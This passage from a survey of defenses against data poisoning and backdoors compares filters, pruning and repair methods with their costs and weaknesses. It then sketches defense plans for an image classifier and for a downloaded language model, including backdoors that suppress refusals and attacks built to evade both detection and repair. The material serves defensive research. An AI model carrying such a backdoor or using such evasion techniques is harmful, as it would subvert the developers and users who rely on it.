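Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$, learned along with the extractor, controls how much the closest images dominate the vote. SAGE removes the image if the vote is at least 0.5.

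Suppose the attacker has poisoned some of the parrot photos, and $\tau$ is 13. The similarities below are invented.

| Image being judged | Similarity to the 2 poisons | Similarity to the 2 clean parrots | Similarity to the 18 other clean images | Vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned parrot | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | Remove |
| Clean parrot | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Keep |

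For the poisoned parrot, each poison has about 3.7 times the weight of each clean parrot, and the 18 other images have almost no weight. The clean parrot also resembles the poisons, which are pictures of parrots too, but it is slightly closer to the clean parrots in the verified set. If that set had no clean parrots and 20 images from other classes, the clean parrot's vote would be 0.95 and SAGE would remove it.

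Han and colleagues saw this problem when they tested SAGE. With two clean images from each class, it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images. When they chose the clean images without balancing the classes, it wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200, and it needed about five known poisons instead of two to catch most of the remaining poisons. The number of clean images needed therefore grows with the number of classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so two per class would be 400 images.

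The result also depends on $\tau$, which the paper gives as about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another, apparently for the same settings. With $\tau = 3.5$, the poisoned parrot would get a vote of only 0.31 and stay in the training set.

On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues tested three targeted clean-label attacks with 500 poisons each. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average while removing between 769 and 995 images. It reduced the attack success rate to zero for two of the attacks and to at most 5%, or one success in 20 trials, for the third. That third attack, gradient matching, gives the clearest comparison with other defenses. The figures below are for one noise level:

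| Defense | Verified examples | Poisons removed | All images removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 22 | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 0, but trusts all labels | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC, which removes examples with isolated gradients | 0 | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| Meta-Sift, removing its lowest-ranked images | 0 | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |

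The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta-Sift, which was designed to find clean images rather than every poisoned one. The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 225 of 50,000 images, yet accuracy fell by almost five percentage points, so the way Han and colleagues retrained the models probably caused much of the loss.

SAGE was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons and reduced the success rate of the one attack tested from 30% to 10%. It was also less effective against backdoors. With 500 correctly labeled poisons in CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but three other backdoors still worked 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. A defense called FLARE reduced those three to 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%, compared with above 92% for SAGE.

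The figure of 22 verified examples understates the work if the defender doesn't already have two known poisons. If 1% of images are poisoned, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 randomly chosen images to find two. Inspectors who missed 86% of poisons, like those in Zeng and colleagues' study, would have to check about 1,400, and would also flag many clean images. SAGE is therefore best suited to a defender who has already investigated an attack and wants to find the remaining poisons.

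Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with mistakes in the verified set, which could matter a lot when each class has only two clean images. They also did not test adaptive attacks, but they point out that an attacker could make the poisons less similar to one another. Two known examples would then reveal little about the rest, though each poison might be less effective.

### Repairing a model without any data

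A defender who downloads a model may have no training data to filter and no clean images. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents channel-Lipschitz pruning, which repairs such a model using only its parameters. The method assumes that a backdoor makes parts of the network unusually sensitive, because a small trigger has to change the model's output.

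A convolutional network's layers are made up of channels, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the input image. The exact value is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. Within a layer, the bounds differ only by the spectral norm of each channel's own weights, $\sigma(W_k)$, which measures how much those weights can stretch their input. The defender calculates it for every channel $k$ and deletes the channel if

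$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that layer, and $u$ is a number that the defender chooses. For example, if 63 channels have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 3, the mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation 0.25. With $u = 3$, the threshold is 1.78, so the defender deletes only the channel with a norm of 3.

To check the assumption, Zheng and colleagues measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In the backdoored network they examined, the channels whose outputs changed the most usually had high bounds too.

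Channel-Lipschitz pruning, which works without clean data, did better on average than methods that used it. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. With 500 clean images, fine-tuning reduced the average success rate only to 36%, and fine-pruning to 39%. On Tiny ImageNet, channel-Lipschitz pruning reduced the rate from 97.5% to 1.9%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 clean images left it at 56%. The pruning took 2.9 seconds on a CPU, compared with 12 to 26 seconds on a GPU for the other methods.

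The main difficulty is choosing $u$. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, and recommend 3 to 4 for most networks, but the best value for the VGG-16 network was about 9. If $u$ is too low, the method deletes channels that the model needs. A defender without data can't measure the resulting loss of accuracy, but one with a few hundred labeled images could.

The method also protects against fewer attacks than a filter like De-Pois, because it only removes backdoors that produce unusually large weights. Clean-label backdoors left the narrowest range of suitable values for $u$, perhaps because their channels stand out less. One with a poison rate of 1% still succeeded about 10% of the time after the repair. An attacker who controls the training could presumably also keep the weights small while installing the backdoor.

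## Comparing defenses on all four properties

Channel-Lipschitz pruning repairs a model in seconds without any data, but it removes only backdoors that leave unusually large weights. Most other defenses are also strong on some properties and weak on others. The table compares 13 defenses and, where possible, gives iteration cost as the number of extra training runs on 50,000 images.

| Defense | Timing | Iteration cost | Attack coverage | Verified set |
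|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Before training | About 1 run | Backdoors whose poisons form a separate group in the features | None |
| Sever | Before training | About 1 run per round | Indiscriminate attacks | None |
| De-Pois | Before training | Training an image generator and a scoring network | Several types of attack, in tests | 20% of the training set |
| SAGE | Before training | One pass over the data, with a feature extractor trained once | Targeted clean-label attacks; some protection against clean-label backdoors | 2 clean images per class and 2 known poisons |
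| Meta-Sift | Before training | About 0.1 runs | Finds clean images under many attacks | None |
| Anti-backdoor learning | During training | No extra runs | Backdoors that the network learns early | None |
| Clipping gradients and adding noise | During training | Equivalent to about 9 runs | Attacks with very few poisons; mixed results otherwise | None |
| Deep partition aggregation | During training | Little in training, but every prediction needs all the models | Any attack, up to a small number of changes (guaranteed) | None |
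| Neural Cleanse | On the trained model | 0.08 runs for 10 labels, 7.7 for 1,000 | Backdoors with a small patch as trigger | About 1,000 images |
| Fine-pruning | On the trained model | A short fine-tuning | Backdoors that use idle neurons | Hundreds of labeled images |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | On the trained model | Almost none | Backdoors that leave large weights | None |
| Dummy backdoor | On the trained model | Two short fine-tunings | Language-model backdoors whose goal the defender guesses | Requests and refusals for that goal |
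| STRIP | On inputs in use | 10 to 100 predictions per input | Backdoors that work on any image | Up to 100 images, without labels |

Some of these placements are debatable. Spectral signatures and Sever need a trained model to find suspicious examples, but they produce a cleaned dataset, so they count as acting before training. Deep partition aggregation spans several stages, from splitting the data to counting the votes. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) lists voting ensembles under deployment, when the vote takes place. The table lists the method under training because its guarantee depends on which examples each model learned from, so a defender can't add the guarantee to a finished model. Surveys also differ on NAD, which repairs a backdoored model with a small clean set. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists it as a training-time defense, presumably because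 the repair involves further training.

Coverage is harder to judge than timing. Fine-pruning assumes nothing about the trigger's shape, which suggests broad coverage, but it was originally tested only on fixed patterns. Lukas and Kerschbaum later tested it with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and a limit of two percentage points on lost clean accuracy. Attack success rates after fine-pruning ranged from 14% to 100% across six backdoors. Meta-Sift selects images for another defense to use, so its coverage depends on that defense.

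Researchers usually supply Neural Cleanse with 1,000 images, but a trigger search may need fewer. A related detector in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) was right more than 80% of the time with ten clean images per class.

### Links that follow by logic

The timing of a defense determines the minimum access a defender needs. Any filter that acts before training, including one not yet invented, needs access to the training data, and any defense that acts during training needs control of the training algorithm. A defender's access doesn't determine the timing, because a developer who repairs a finished model may still have all the training data.

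A defense that detects poison must also assume something about the data or the attack. For example, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photos without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. An attacker may not need to tamper with the data at all. In the original ImageNet, tennis balls already work as a trigger for the class "tennis ball", and on CIFAR-10, adding antlers to a photo makes a model more likely to answer "deer". A defense with no verified set depends entirely on its assumptions and covers only the attacks that fit them. Verified examples help, but a few hundred ordinary cat photos wouldn't be enough to determine whether the hats were an attack.

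Guarantees limit what a model can learn from rare examples. Suppose only five photos in a dataset show a certain breed of dog. If a prediction is certified against five removals, it must stay the same when the defender deletes those photos, so the model can't have relied on them to recognize the breed. The loss in accuracy depends on the task. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples, which helps explain why certificates are small on realistic image datasets.

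### Patterns with exceptions

Defenses that need no verified data often add computation or discard good examples. The defender has to infer what normal data looks like from the suspect data itself, usually by training a model on it, and the result can be imprecise. In Han and colleagues' tests with models trained from scratch, EPIC, which uses no verified examples, discarded far more clean images than SAGE and found far fewer poisons.

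Defenses for language models show a similar pattern. *BackFlush* (2026) observes that most detection methods for these models rely on repeated fine-tuning or exhaustive trigger search. Other methods need labeled models instead of clean examples. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) examines adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behavior. Its detector classified every test adapter correctly without running the model, but the defender must first train it on adapters known to be benign or poisoned.

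Channel-Lipschitz pruning is one exception, since it needs neither data nor much computation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also uses only the parameters, and it recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. Deep k-NN deleted only 205 to 406 CIFAR-10 images without a verified set, although it relies on every label. A large verified set doesn't guarantee that a defense needs little computation either. De-Pois has the largest verified set in the table and still has to train two networks.

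Guarantees usually require many models or reduce accuracy, but to varying degrees. Voting, which needs many models, loses little accuracy on handwritten digits. Researchers have also certified ordinary training of smaller models without splitting the data, so guarantees don't always require many models.

### Judging detection and repair together

Researchers usually test detectors and repairs separately. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that separate testing underestimates both, because an attacker who makes a backdoor harder to remove also tends to make it easier to detect. Adding poisoned images strengthens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, which helps the backdoor survive a repair but also makes the model respond more strongly to anything resembling the trigger.

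They tested this on six backdoor attacks. To measure how well a backdoor survives, they tried to repair the poisoned model with a small trusted set, stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by two percentage points, and recorded the remaining attack success rate. They counted a model as repaired if that rate was 5% or less. To measure detectability, they compared the anomaly scores a detector gave to poisoned and clean models. On this measure, 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means every poisoned model scored higher than every clean one.

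Their repair, based on a technique called Pivotal Tuning, keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model with parameters $\tilde{\theta}$ and fine-tunes another copy, $\theta^{*}$, to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta^{*}) + \lambda_S\, S(\tilde{\theta}, \theta^{*}) + \lambda_P \lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^{*} \rVert_2.$$

The first term keeps the answers on trusted images correct, and the last keeps the parameters close to where they started. The middle term changes how the model represents its classes. If $C_i$ is the average feature vector of class $i$ in the frozen copy and $\hat{C}_i$ the average in the tuned copy, then

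$$S = \sum_{i<j} \left[ \cos(C_i - C_j,\; \hat{C}_i - \hat{C}_j) + \cos(\hat{C}_i, \hat{C}_j) \right].$$

This quantity is large when the tuned copy separates its classes along the same directions as the frozen one. The first term keeps the labels of clean images fixed as their features move, but nothing does the same for triggered images. The method assumes that the attacker controls only the data. Such an attacker influences what the model learns but not how the parameters encode it, so there is probably a nearby set of parameters without the backdoor.

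For each class, the detector then searches for a trigger that makes the original model predict that class while the repaired model still classifies the image correctly. The natural features that cause false alarms in an ordinary trigger search tend to cause errors in both models, so this comparison helps rule them out.

On CIFAR-10, a patch backdoor with five poisoned images worked 69% of the time and had a detectability of 0.56. With 20 images, it worked 99% of the time and detectability rose to 0.80. On ImageNet, raising the number of poisoned images from 100 to 4,000 increased the success rate from 3% to 93% and detectability from 0.57 to 0.96.

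The ImageNet results also show why a defender should use both methods:

| Trigger | Attack success rate before repair | Detectability | After repair with 1% trusted data | After repair with 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97% | 0.97 | 20% | 4% |
| Faint pattern, with poisons made harder to separate | 56% | 0.95 | 44% | 5% |
| Patches, with poisons made harder to separate | 75% | 1.00 | 48% | 3% |
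| Optimized noise, clean labels | 46% | 0.55 | 7% | 2% |
| Reflection, clean labels | 74% | 1.00 | 3% | 1% |
| Slight warping, clean labels | 20% | 0.63 | 2% | 2% |

With 1% trusted data, half the attacks (three backdoors) clearly survived the repair, but the detector identified their models almost perfectly. The detector was close to chance on the optimized noise, which the repair reduced to 7%. A defender who uses both can reject the models with the three surviving backdoors and repair the others. On CIFAR-10, detectability was only 0.65 to 0.76, but the repair left no attack above 4% with 500 trusted images.

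The trade-off appears in these experiments but may not hold in general. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three ImageNet models for each setting in their detection tests, and they poisoned pretrained models by fine-tuning instead of training from scratch. For the clean-label attacks on ImageNet, they had to repeat each poisoned image 50 times. They also built an attack that escapes both defenses. The attacker controls the training and hides the backdoor in a random subset of the parameters, which breaks the assumption behind the repair. The backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after the repair, with a detectability of at most 0.66.

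An adaptive attacker who could only poison the data did less well. The attacker split a trigger into eight pieces, put one piece on each poisoned image, and later used several together. The backdoor survived the repair at least 35% of the time but was easy to detect. Results were similar for CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. With 1% trusted data, the repair couldn't remove most backdoors without a larger loss of accuracy, but the detector still reliably found them.

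### Choosing defenses for a classifier trained on scraped photos

Suppose a team has scraped 50,000 photos in ten classes and has 50 verified images, five per class. It controls the data, the training and the finished model, so it can use defenses at any stage, and its main constraint is the size of the verified set. Fifty images are far too few for De-Pois, and Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair used 500. SAGE needs 20 clean images for ten classes, but it also needs two known poisons. If 1% of the scraped photos are poisoned, a perfect inspector checking 50 at random has a 9% chance of finding two or more.

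The source of the 50 images matters too. If the team chose them by eye from the scraped data, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is a clean-label poison. This estimate uses the error rates of Zeng and colleagues' annotators and again assumes that 1% of the photos are poisoned. The team could avoid this problem by taking the photos itself.

Taking more photos is probably the best option. At one minute each, 450 more would take seven and a half hours and give the team the 500 it needs for the repair. If that isn't possible, Meta-Sift can select 500 from the scraped data. As a rough check, the team could first mix its 50 verified images into that data. If Meta-Sift ranks them as unlikely to be clean, its settings probably don't suit the dataset.

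The team could then proceed as follows:

1. Train the classifier on all the scraped photos in the ordinary way.
2. Plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and use it to choose settings for the repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum did this for every defense they compared, since a defender can't measure the success rate of an unknown attack.
3. Repair a copy of the real model and search for triggers that work on the original but not on the repaired version.
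4. If the search finds nothing suspicious, deploy the repaired model.
5. If it finds a likely trigger, look for that trigger in the training photos. Two confirmed poisons are enough to run SAGE, after which the team can retrain on the filtered data.

Steps 1 to 4, including Meta-Sift but not choosing the settings, would add perhaps a third of a training run. If the alarm sounds, the second training run adds the most computation. Han and colleagues trained SAGE's feature extractor in about 30 minutes and then filtered 50,000 images in four minutes.

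Other options look worse for this team. Spectral signatures would add a full training run and delete many good photos. Anti-backdoor learning needs less compute, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes most training-time defenses as largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy backdoors. Voting would guarantee protection against only a few poisoned photos and would lower accuracy considerably.

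The plan might give worse results with images from Meta-Sift, because Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired their models with truly clean images. Their tests left out targeted attacks, which have no trigger to search for. A team worried about these attacks could clean its photos with a diffusion model before training, if it can accept a loss of accuracy. The plan also wouldn't scale to 1,000 classes without more trusted data. Fifty images can't include even one per class, and the ImageNet repair needed about 31,000.

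### Choosing defenses for a downloaded language model

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a downloaded language model but has never seen the model's training data. It has the model's parameters and its own fine-tuning examples, and it controls the fine-tuning process. Filters such as GradSentry or a model judge can therefore screen only the fine-tuning examples.

Any backdoor already in the model is harder to deal with. The company can start with a check that needs only text queries. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that gives a model an ordinary prompt, then repeatedly feeds its answer back as the next prompt. With 20 starting prompts per model, the method found backdoors in five of six models. Only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to a backdoor, so using several is essential. Four steps per prompt were enough, for a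 total of 80 queries per model. The company also needs a way to recognize malicious output.

A defense can also look for poison that the model has memorized. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that samples text from the model, extracts repeated phrases, and tests them as triggers. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal, but it may miss triggers that depend on context. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one in 512 texts from the scanner's sampling step was related to a backdoor about Harry Potter.

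If the company knows what behavior it fears, it can search for triggers directly. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the feared behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger.

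These results are less encouraging because Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger to the list of candidates. A company that doesn't know the trigger would have to try every token in the vocabulary, and would still miss triggers made of several tokens or a writing style. A high rank also doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. In one model, a typical random token led to obeying harmful requests 53% of the time, though a model that so many random tokens can unlock is a poor choice even without a backdoor. Measuring how each token changes the link between the parameters and the feared behavior removed most of these false leads, but it requires access to the parameters.

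If any of these checks gives a clear alarm, the company should probably download another model. If none does, it should still attempt a repair, since the checks miss many backdoors. Of the repairs already described, the dummy-backdoor method is the best candidate, provided the company can list the goals an attacker might have. Pruning is less reliable. Hughes and colleagues found that removing half the attention heads (parts of the network that relate words to one another) roughly halved the success of backdoors that suppress refusals. But pruning 90% of a model could make backdoors that change its tone work more often, even as its general ability fell to chance.

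The company can then fine-tune the repaired model on its filtered data and run the checks again, in case the new data introduced a backdoor. If the model passes, the risk is lower but not zero, because whoever trained the original model could have planted a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that a tamper-proof record of training data would let developers filter out poison before training and use the saved data to guide audits afterward. Such a record wouldn't stop the attack in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that tampers only with random numbers.

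### What the four properties leave out

Two defenses can sit close together in the table but affect clean accuracy very differently. When Abad and colleagues ran defenses on CIFAR-100 without any poison, anti-backdoor learning left an average accuracy of 79.9%, while CBD, which also acts during training, left 44.1%. A developer who used CBD on clean data would therefore lose much of the model's accuracy. Measuring the loss also takes enough test data. With only 50 test images and a model that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the team with the scraped photos couldn't reliably detect a two-point drop. Holding back several thousand scraped photos for testing would work better, even if a few are poisoned.

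The amount of good data a defense discards is related to accuracy but worth reporting separately, especially when examples are expensive. On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC removed about 40,000 of 100,000 images, yet the targeted attack succeeded 30% of the time, the same as with no defense. SAGE removed only 187 images and was more effective. Both filters act before the final model is complete, and a developer could not predict this difference from their timing or iteration cost.

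Timing is also a poor guide to what access a defense needs to a finished model. Channel-Lipschitz pruning needs the parameters, STRIP needs the probability of each class, and the method that feeds a language model's answers back to it needs only text. A customer who uses a model through a company's website may be able to run only the last.

Finally, a defense's attack coverage does not always show how hard anyone has tried to break it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that attacks needing few resources broke three successive versions of its rule for choosing which parameters to read. That record gives a defender more information than SAGE's, even though it may look worse, because SAGE's evaluation included no adaptive attacks.
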